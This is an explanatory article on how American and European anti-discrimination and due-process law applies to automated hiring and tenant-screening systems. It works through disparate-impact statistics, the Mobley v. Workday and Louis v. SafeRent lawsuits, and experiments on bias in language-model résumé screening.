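# Civil rights law and automated decision systems in the United States and Europe

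## What civil rights law requires of a decision about a person

Civil rights law limits the grounds on which employers, landlords, lenders and public agencies may reject people, and it also sets procedural rules for public agencies. In the United States, the main statutes are the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whose Title VII governs employment, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The Constitution adds guarantees of equal protection and due process, which bind government. The European Union has comparable directives, which member states write into national law. These laws all prohibit discrimination based on listed traits, called protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability.

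Most of this law predates the software that now ranks job applicants, scores tenants and flags benefit claims, but it still applies to that software. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other federal agencies, takes the position that existing legal authority covers automated systems as it does other practices. The legal tests are difficult to apply to software because lawyers designed them for foremen's decisions, diploma requirements and written exams.

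### How a scoring system reaches a decision

Suppose a warehouse company wants software to sort its applicants. The developer, which makes the system, gathers past employees' applications and records of how their employment went. Someone chooses the outcome to predict, called the label, which in this example is whether the employee stayed for a year. A statistical procedure finds the weights on the application details that best reproduce the known outcomes. The resulting model gives each new application a score, such as 0.72 for an estimated 72 percent chance of staying. The company, called the deployer, sets a cutoff of 0.60, interviews the applicants who score above it, and rejects the rest by email.

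People choose the records, the label, the inputs and the cutoff, and any of these choices can disadvantage a racial group even if nobody gives the model a person's race.

A poorly chosen label can produce a racial disparity even when race is not an input. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in 2019 for a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The developer had trained the model to predict future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so even if the model predicted costs accurately, Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients flagged for help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

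Unrepresentative data cause a different error. Suppose that 950 of the warehouse's 1,000 past employees were men, and that men with a year's gap in their work history tended to quit early. Among the 50 women, gaps mostly reflected childcare and had no connection with quitting. A model trained on these records will weight gaps mostly according to the pattern among the men, so it will give a woman with a gap a low score even though gaps did not predict quitting among the company's women.

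A proxy is an input that can stand in for a protected characteristic because the two correlate. The high school diploma was once a strong proxy for race. Census figures cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) show that 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school in 1960, compared with 12 percent of Black men. A model that gave heavy weight to the diploma would have favoured white applicants without any record of race. Removing the diploma might not help much, since postcode, school name and work history can together carry much of the same information. But a proxy can also be relevant to the job, as a diploma may well be for a laboratory technician. The law therefore does not ban correlated inputs outright, and much of the litigation concerns which of them an employer can justify.

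### Disparate treatment

American law has two main theories of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, usually called intentional discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Under Title VII, an employer may not refuse to hire, dismiss or underpay a person because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991, a plaintiff has been able to establish a violation by proving that the characteristic was a motivating factor, even if other factors also played a part. An employer cannot use business necessity as a defence to disparate treatment.

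Employers rarely admit that they meant to discriminate, so courts allow plaintiffs to prove intent indirectly. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a rejected applicant can start by showing that he belonged to a protected group, was qualified, and was turned down while the job stayed open. The employer must then offer a lawful reason, and the applicant may try to prove that the reason is a pretext.

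An employer can discriminate intentionally without hostility. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a public employer took larger pension contributions from women because women live longer on average. The plan was unlawful even though the average was correct, because Title VII protects individuals and many women die younger than many men. The same reasoning applies to a hiring model that takes sex as an input and lowers women's scores, even if doing so improves its predictions.

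### Disparate impact

Disparate impact law covers neutral practices that have an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group. The plaintiff does not have to prove intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court adopted the theory in *Griggs*, a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina.

Duke Power employed 95 people there, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company kept Black workers in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests, in addition to a high school diploma, from new employees who wanted to work in any other department. Black employees already in the Labor Department now needed a diploma to transfer out, though a few months later the company let them qualify by passing two tests instead, one of general intelligence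 and one of mechanical comprehension. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school.

The Court ruled unanimously against Duke Power. It held that good intent does not save requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. The company had adopted both requirements without studying whether they predicted performance, and white employees who had never met them were doing well and being promoted in the departments concerned. The evidence of unequal effect was cruder than a court would probably accept today, but the gaps were so wide that the Court did not need finer measurement. The diploma figures described the men of a whole state, and the test figures (58 percent of whites passing, 6 percent of Black test-takers) came from another employer's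 case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII.

In 1989, in *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, the Supreme Court made disparate impact claims harder to win by leaving plaintiffs with the burden of persuasion on whether the employer's practice was justified. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 moved that burden to the employer and wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII.

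The plaintiff has to identify a particular employment practice and prove that it causes a disparate impact. Showing that a workforce differs in composition from the surrounding population is not enough. An exception in the U.S. Code may matter a good deal for software. If the plaintiff can show that the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The plaintiff could then challenge the score from a model with several hundred interacting inputs without isolating the input responsible.

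The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress did not define either phrase. For a test or score, the usual evidence is a validation study, which compares people's results with their performance on the job. A model that accurately predicts its label, such as a supervisor's rating, can still fail this requirement if the label is a bad measure of the work.

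An employer who proves the justification can still lose if the plaintiff shows that there was a less discriminatory alternative and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Such an alternative is another practice that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller unequal effect. There were few alternatives to a diploma rule, but a developer can often drop an input or change the label to produce many versions of a model that perform about equally well. These versions may differ a lot in their effect on each group.

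Lawyers disagree about how well the alternative must perform. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact, inserts the words "equally effective" in square brackets when it describes this stage. Those words are not in the statute, which refers to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. Lawyers also disagree about what that law was. A model that is half a percentage point less accurate but removes most of a racial gap would pass a loose version of the test and fail a strict one.

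The statute forbids only *unjustified* disparate impact, as Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, stresses in her essay on AI hiring tools, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows 2026). It does not demand equal results, though critics of the doctrine often describe it that way. Whether the threat of liability nonetheless pushes employers towards racial balancing is a harder question, and Burrows and the Office of Legal Counsel flatly disagree about it.

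Disparate impact theory is also limited because it comes from statutes and has no equivalent in the Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral government practice does not violate equal protection merely because it falls more heavily on one race; the challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose. The Court recognised disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Many states have their own versions of the theory, and fourteen attorneys general restated theirs in the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, adding that federal agencies cannot rewrite statutes by memorandum.

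### Measuring an unequal effect

Suppose the warehouse's software scores 100 white and 100 Black applicants, and that 60 white and 42 Black applicants clear the cutoff. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

The EEOC and other federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact when the selection tool uses AI.

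A ratio of 0.70 could still be luck. To check, a statistician asks how large a gap chance alone would tend to produce if both groups had the same underlying probability of selection. Overall, 102 of the 200 applicants succeeded, a rate of 0.51. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' rates is

√(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.071

The observed difference is 0.18, so z = 0.18 ÷ 0.071, or about 2.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ninety. The usual statistical threshold is a z of 1.96, which corresponds to one time in twenty. The Supreme Court has referred loosely to "two or three standard deviations".

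If each group had only ten people, and the company selected six white and four Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.67, slightly worse than before, but z would be only about 0.9. Drawing ten of the twenty names at random would produce a split at least this uneven about two times in three. If one job had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white one, the ratio would be exactly 1.

| Applicants per group | White selected | Black selected | Impact ratio | z |
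|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 5,800 | 0.97 | 2.9 |

The bottom row shows the opposite problem, which is more likely with software that screens applicants in bulk. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but the gap is only two percentage points. The guidelines address both problems. A difference smaller than the four-fifths threshold may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one might not if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000).

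The four-fifths rule is a screening device. It was never binding law, because Title VII lets the EEOC issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The commission is trying to withdraw the guidelines that contain the rule and has sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would leave the statute in place, and plaintiffs would still have to prove an impact by some method.

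### The European tests

European Union law makes a similar distinction under different names. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A defendant generally cannot justify it except on a few grounds, such as genuine occupational requirements, though the exceptions for age are wider. Treatment based on a very close proxy for a protected characteristic can also count as direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused on that ground.

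Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 defines it as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The defendant can justify the practice by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Court of Justice had developed this proportionality test in *Bilka* (1986), in which a German department store restricted part-time workers' access to its pension scheme and most of those affected were women. A practice is not necessary if a less harmful method would achieve the same aim, so the defendant has to show that no such method exists. In American law, the plaintiff has to prove that there is a less harmful alternative.

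The burden of proof shifts in Europe too, for both direct and indirect discrimination. If a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. European law has no four-fifths rule. Secrecy can count against the defendant. In *Danfoss* (1989), the court held that an employer must prove its pay system does not discriminate if the system is wholly opaque and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. But *Meister* (2012) held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the file of the person hired, and that a refusal to disclose anything is only one of the facts a court may weigh.

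EU rules against racial discrimination cover employment, education, social protection and housing, while those on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation cover little beyond employment. Many national laws are broader.

### Fair procedure

If a system makes equally bad mistakes about everyone, discrimination law gives little protection to the people it harms. American due process may help them if the decision-maker is a government body.

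New York City had been stopping welfare payments before holding hearings. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because a person wrongly cut off could be left with nothing to live on while waiting. Recipients were entitled to timely notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to confront witnesses against them, a lawyer if they could retain one, and an impartial decision-maker who explained the decision using the evidence from the hearing.

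*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) turned the question of how much process is due into a balance of three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

George Eldridge lost his case over the termination of his disability benefits. The Court reasoned that these benefits did not depend on financial need, that the decisions rested largely on medical reports, and that a later hearing could restore the money. For automated decisions, the risk of error matters most. A high error rate is direct evidence of that risk, and people cannot catch an error if the notice gives no usable reasons. The Constitution does not require private employers and landlords to hold such a hearing, though a statute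 may impose duties on them.

### Three points of conflict

**Intent is hard to locate in a model, because its weights have no motive.** A developer who picks postcode in order to exclude Black applicants commits disparate treatment, but a model fitted without that aim could give postcode the same weight. A court would have to look for intent in what people knew and chose: which label they used, what testing showed them, and whether they kept selling or using the product afterwards.

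**The deployer and developer hold the evidence.** A rejected applicant has only an email, while the deployer has the selection rates and the developer may hold the training data and the alternative models it tested and dropped. American plaintiffs usually obtain such material only after a judge has found their complaint plausible. The Office of Legal Counsel would require them to show, even at that early stage, that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity. This is difficult for applicants, who may not know that software made the decision.

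**Correcting a disparity may require using the protected characteristic.** Computing an impact ratio requires knowing or estimating applicants' race, which is easier to defend than using race to correct the disparity. In the example above, the company could close the gap by lowering the cutoff for Black applicants until 60 of them passed, but that would be illegal because the U.S. Code forbids adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment tests by race or sex. Retraining the model without a suspect input and applying one cutoff to everybody looks safer, though the company would still be choosing the new model partly for its racial results. Lawyers have disagreed about how far that choice is itself disparate treatment since *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which limits an employer's freedom to discard a test because of the racial pattern of its scores.

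## Job applicants and a software vendor: Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring software is a suit against a developer rather than an employer. Workday sells Workday Recruiting, which companies use to post jobs and to collect and sort applications. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools, and that all of them rejected him.

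*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes some of these applications. Mobley was working on contract for Hewlett Packard Enterprise when he applied for a post there whose requirements, he says, matched the job he was already doing. The company rejected him the next month. The insurer Unum rejected him at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied.

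Mobley complained to the EEOC in June 2021 (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, 2025) and sued Workday in February 2023. He alleged intentional discrimination and disparate impact. He brought his claims under Title VII, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA), which protects workers aged 40 and over.

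### Whether a vendor can be liable

These statutes bind employers and employment agencies. Mobley had never applied to work at Workday, so he first argued that it was an employment agency. The court dismissed that complaint in January 2024. According to the legal blog Law and the Workplace (2024), the court found that the complaint gave few details about how Mobley had applied and didn't say whether the tools used the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. Mobley amended the complaint a month later to add the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The EEOC filed a brief supporting him.

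Judge Rita Lin accepted the agency theory in July 2024. All three statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Federal appeals courts elsewhere had held that an outside firm becomes an agent when an employer hands over a function that employers traditionally perform. One of those cases concerned a benefits administrator whose mortality tables gave men higher pensions than women. Workday's customers had allegedly handed over the work of rejecting applicants at the screening stage and recommending who should go forward. Mobley could quote Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Lin saw no legal difference between delegating that work to a person and to software.

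She added that a vendor is not an employer's agent if its software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. For example, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and deletes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not its agent. Neither is an email provider that carries the rejections.

Lin posed a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. It seemed to Lin that without agency liability, nobody would be liable.

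In the same ruling, the court rejected the employment agency theory for good. An employment agency "procures" workers, meaning it finds candidates for employers or jobs for candidates. Mobley had found the postings himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday's software only after he had decided to apply. Screening people who have already applied is not procurement. Fetch, a newer Workday feature that suggests people for open jobs, looks closer to what an agency does, but Workday acquired it only in 2024.

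In a 2025 brief opposing a group action, Workday replied that employers buy a standard product, as they might buy Microsoft Word, and can turn its features on, turn them off or ignore them. A person can still read every application, according to Workday. Employers can also set a rule that rejects anyone unwilling to relocate and emails them at once, without using AI. Such a rule would also explain a rejection at 1:50 in the morning, so the timing of Mobley's emails is decent evidence of automation but weak evidence of AI.

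Candidate Skills Match is harder to fit into this account, because Workday's model grades how well each application matches the employer's posting. Workday acknowledges that this optional feature uses AI to extract skills from the posting and the application, and that it reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An employer that reads only the "strong" applications has delegated some of its screening to Workday, even if it was free to read the others.

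Lin's theory is also weak on the question of control. In ordinary agency law an agent acts under the principal's control, yet she stressed that Mobley had not alleged that customers tightly controlled the tools. Workday also argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for their agents but does not make the agents themselves liable. Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late and that it was wrong in any case. Because she is a trial judge, other courts need not follow her ruling. Colorado has since legislated on how to divide fault between developers and deployers.

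Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims. She found it plausible that the tools could infer his race from his Morehouse degree and his age from his graduation year. But he had alleged at most that Workday knew the tools had unequal effects, which is not the same as intending them. He may ask to revive the claims if he finds proof of intent during discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

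### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) applied a lenient test. At this stage a plaintiff needs only substantial allegations that the members are "similarly situated", and certification only means that the others receive notice of the suit. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned, so notice might go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to withhold notice. Workday told *The Independent*, correctly, that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence" (quoted in People of Color in Tech, 2026).

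The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Lin gave that phrase three elements:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
- the result was not a recommendation to hire;
- the employer received the result, or the software rejected the application automatically.

The judge left the two sides to negotiate which grades count as a recommendation. A "low" from Candidate Skills Match could qualify as a denial, but she did not decide whether a "good" could too.

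More plaintiffs then joined, adding sex discrimination claims and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. In March 2026 Lin allowed disparate impact claims to proceed but told the plaintiffs to repair the California claims and one disability claim (Mealey's, *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt*, 2026). They succeeded on June 22. The employment lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the new complaint tied the conduct to California by alleging that Workday designs, maintains and controls the tools from its headquarters there. Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision under which an employer's agent is directly liable for its own conduct. Under California law, then, the plaintiffs do not have to prove that any particular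 customer broke the law, and applicants who live in other states may be able to sue.

The federal age claim is less secure. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held that the ADEA allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. If the Ninth Circuit sides with the other two courts, the collective's federal claim will fail regardless of what the software does. The ADEA also gives defendants an easier justification than Title VII does, because they can rely on a reasonable factor other than age without proving business necessity.

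On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined by then, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

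No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. In 2024 Judge Lin had to take Mobley's allegations as true, and she inferred a disparity largely from the rejection of all his applications. She compared this to a single employer rejecting a hundred qualified applicants like him.

Some rough arithmetic shows how far that inference goes. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, as Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of 100 applications independently had that chance of success, the probability that all would fail is

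(1 − 27/356)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

or about one in 2,700. But if the chance for the jobs Mobley wanted was 2 percent, the probability rises to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about one in eight. His applications were not independent either, since any weakness in his résumé would have counted against him every time. The rejections were a good reason to investigate, but they cannot distinguish a biased tool from a résumé that many employers would have passed over anyway.

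In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as a class over decisions left to local managers' discretion. It added that applicants who had all faced the same biased test could sue together. Judge Lin treats Workday's AI as that kind of test. In her view, the applicants share the question of whether the system has a disparate impact on older applicants, however much weight each employer gives its results.

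Workday disputes this premise in its November filings. It identifies three challenged features: Candidate Skills Match, Fetch, and Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening. Workday says that two different companies built them, using different training data, and that each customer configures them. If so, a finding about one feature would prove little about the others. The plaintiffs would have to show that the features share a component, or prove their case feature by feature.

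**The applicant pool.** Even a single feature is hard to assess across employers. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and it recommends applicants of all ages at the same rate within each firm:

| | Under 40 recommended | 40 and over recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Employer B | 2 of 20 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Combined | 52 of 120 (43%) | 20 of 120 (17%) |

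The combined impact ratio is 0.38, far below four-fifths, although there was no disparity among either employer's applicants. The gap arises because older people mostly applied to the more selective firm. Pooling can also hide a real disparity. The usual remedy is to compare applicants for the same job and then combine the results, which requires detailed records from every employer. Lin ruled that members of the collective need not show they were qualified, but a statistician would also have to check whether the age groups differed in skills relevant to the job.

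A sound analysis would require data on which features each employer had switched on, and on each applicant's score, outcome, age, race and sex. Workday hosts the applications, but its contracts restrict its access to them. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that when the plaintiffs subpoenaed customers, some told them to ask Workday. Beeler urged the parties to work out a solution.

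The judge also let Workday withhold its own bias tests. Attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the testing was meant to inform legal advice. This gives companies a reason to run such tests through their lawyers. New York City's audit law, by contrast, requires employers to publish results for some hiring tools. The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's demographic reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

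The gaps in the data now help the defence. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age when identifying people to notify. Workday also points out that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, yet the declarations describe the same silence and rejections from both groups. This would weaken the plaintiffs' case if the pattern held for comparable jobs, but a few people's recollections of different jobs are a poor sample. Comparing an employer's decisions before and after it enabled a feature would be much more informative.

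### Experiments with language models

Researchers have tested whether language models treat job applicants differently by giving them résumés that differ only in the name or another signal of identity. None of the experiments below tested Workday's products, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. The results depend heavily on how each experiment was set up.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (Jiafu An and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by having them score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned identities. Among applicants with similar experience, education and skills, the models gave women higher scores and Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences would change the probability of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

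Whether a gap of that size matters legally depends on the cutoff. If 50 percent of one group and 47 percent of another pass, the impact ratio is 0.94. With a stricter cutoff that passes 10 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second, the ratio is 0.70.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) found a racial gap in the opposite direction. The study asked commercial and open-weight models whether to interview candidates. With simple prompts and an instruction to avoid bias, the models showed little disparity. When the prompts added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and any gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The models also inferred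 race from college affiliations, so deleting names would not have been enough to prevent this. Listing Morehouse on a résumé could have the same effect, though in these tests it might have helped the applicant.

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) had earlier tested a different kind of model, the embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers and measures how close they are. They used embedding models to match more than 500 résumés with job descriptions, and white-associated names had a significant advantage in 85 percent of the tests. Matching texts this way is more like skills matching than a conversation with a chatbot is.

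The type of model probably explains part of the conflict. Developers train chat models to avoid offensive or prejudiced answers, and this training may overcorrect in some settings, while embedding models mostly reflect associations in the text they learned from. The tasks also differed: one team asked for scores, another for interview decisions and the third for a measure of similarity. Names are also an imperfect signal of race, because they can suggest class or age. In both experiments on chat models, though, women did better than men. Because the results conflict, a court can learn little about one model from evidence about another, or even from evidence about the same model with a different prompt.

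A third experiment from 2025 bears on Workday's argument that people make the decisions. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Caliskan and two colleagues asked 528 participants to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. Professional recruiters with their own jobs at stake might resist more, but staff may still follow a score that their employer is free to ignore.

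### Disability and the individual applicant

Disability claims need different evidence. The ADA forbids tests that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability" unless they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. One person's exclusion can therefore be enough evidence for a claim. Employers must also make reasonable accommodations, such as a different test format, unless that would cause undue hardship.

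Group statistics can easily miss the harm. Suppose 100 applicants have disabilities, five of them are deaf, and all five fail a spoken test. If the other 95 pass at the same 60 percent rate as applicants without disabilities, 57 of the 100 pass and the impact ratio is 0.95, so the test looks fair although no deaf applicant could pass it. Real data are usually less complete than this, because the law generally bars employers from asking about disabilities before making an offer.

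Mobley alleges that some employers made him take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test on which people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse. Workday replies that it neither designs nor grades such tests, and that employers choose whether to add them. HR Dive reported that another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, bases her claim on having asthma and having survived cancer. She alleges that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave, or work patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, as proxies for poor health. Lin allowed that claim to proceed in June 2026.

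Paired résumés can test such an allegation without a count of disabled applicants. Kate Glazko and colleagues (2024) made six versions of one CV, each with extra achievements that implied a disability, such as a disability leadership award. They asked GPT-4 to rank each version against the original ten times. GPT-4 ranked the CV with the extra achievements first in only a quarter of the 60 comparisons.

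Accommodation is a separate problem, because applicants need to know what a test involves before they can ask for changes to it. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and other groups filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and its interview vendor HireVue on behalf of an Indigenous and Deaf woman identified as D.K. D.K., an Intuit employee, had applied for a promotion that required an automated video interview. According to the complaint, she asked for human-generated captions and Intuit refused. She did not get the promotion, and the feedback advised her to practise "active listening". The complaint alleges that automated speech recognition performs worse for deaf speakers and for speakers of some Native American varieties of English.

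Both companies deny the allegations, and HireVue says Intuit did not use HireVue's AI scoring in this interview. If that is right, the claim that software misjudged D.K.'s speech would fail, but the claim about the captions would be unaffected.

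## Tenants and a screening score: Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a 54-year-old Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment at Granada Highlands in Massachusetts. The property manager, Metropolitan Management Group, turned her down because of her SafeRent Score, a number that SafeRent Solutions sells to landlords. Louis offered references from landlords and employers. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". In May 2022 she and another Black voucher holder, Monica Douglas, filed a class action against SafeRent, and Louis also brought claims against Metropolitan.

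### How the score works

Judge Angel Kelley of the federal district court in Massachusetts described the product in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), taking the tenants' allegations as true. The score runs from 200 to 800, and a higher number is supposed to mean a safer tenant. SafeRent calculates it from credit history, bankruptcy records, past-due accounts, payment performance and eviction history, and includes debts unrelated to renting. It weights each factor by how well it predicts "lease performance".

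Each landlord picks a minimum score and can set a range of scores for accepting applicants with conditions. In its report, SafeRent then recommends accepting the applicant, accepting with conditions or declining. Landlords cannot change the scoring formula, and SafeRent does not tell them the weights or the sources of its data.

Metropolitan told Louis by letter that her score was lower than its standards allowed. Douglas's prospective landlord was more specific, citing her credit history and a record from landlord-tenant court. Douglas appealed with the help of a housing advocacy group and got the apartment. Louis rented a different apartment for $200 more a month in an area with a high crime rate.

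### Why the voucher matters

A housing voucher is a public subsidy that a local agency pays directly to the landlord. It covers more than 73 percent of the rent on average, according to Cohen Milstein, one of the firms representing the tenants. Louis's voucher covered about 69 percent, but the SafeRent Score did not take the voucher into account.

Suppose two applicants for a $2,000 apartment have identical credit records, and each will miss one payment in twenty. The landlord's expected loss from the applicant without a voucher is 0.05 × $2,000, or $100 a month. If the other applicant has a voucher like Louis's, she pays only $620 of the rent herself, and the expected loss is $31. A score that treats the two alike overstates the landlord's risk from the voucher holder about threefold.

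A voucher may also make missed payments less likely, because holders can ask to be excused from their minimum rent after a job loss or other hardship. If SafeRent fitted its model mostly to tenants without vouchers, the score reflects how debts predict missed rent among people who pay the full rent themselves. But the subsidy does not cover damage to the apartment or the cost of an eviction, and a tenant can still fall behind on her own share. Only data on voucher holders' tenancies could show whether the score misstates their risk, and by how much.

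The racial effect would come mainly from credit. The complaint cites median credit scores in October 2021 of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. The shares with subprime scores were 45.1, 31.5 and 18.3 percent. If a landlord rejected everyone with a subprime score, and applicants resembled consumers in general, the impact ratios would be

Black applicants: 54.9 ÷ 81.7 = 0.67

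Hispanic applicants: 68.5 ÷ 81.7 = 0.84

The first ratio is well below four-fifths and the second is slightly above it. Counting the voucher could narrow these gaps. If a voucher offsets a weak credit record, a model that included it would pass some applicants who now fail. Those applicants would be disproportionately Black and Hispanic if voucher holders show the same racial gap in credit.

### The 2023 ruling

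SafeRent argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it because it was not a landlord and did not make housing decisions. Workday had raised a similar objection to Derek Mobley's suit, and the judge in that case needed a theory of agency to reject it because Title VII regulates employers. Kelley's task was easier because the housing act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent or "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race or national origin, and does not specify who the defendant must be. The US Department of Justice (2023) had urged the same reading in a statement of interest, a brief the government files in other people's lawsuits.

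Kelley also doubted SafeRent's account of its role. According to the complaint, the company advertised the score as a way to "automate human judgment", alone controlled the formula, and gave landlords the basis for their decisions. If these allegations are true, SafeRent effectively controlled who got an apartment.

The tenants challenged supplying and using the score to judge rental applications because it relied on credit history. They alleged disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants under the federal act and Massachusetts law. Unlike the federal act, Massachusetts law also prohibits discrimination against people because they use a voucher, so the tenants added a state claim on behalf of voucher holders of any race. The state statute applies to particular kinds of businesses, but it also forbids anyone to aid or abet a violation. Kelley held that the aiding and abetting provision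 was enough to keep SafeRent in the case.

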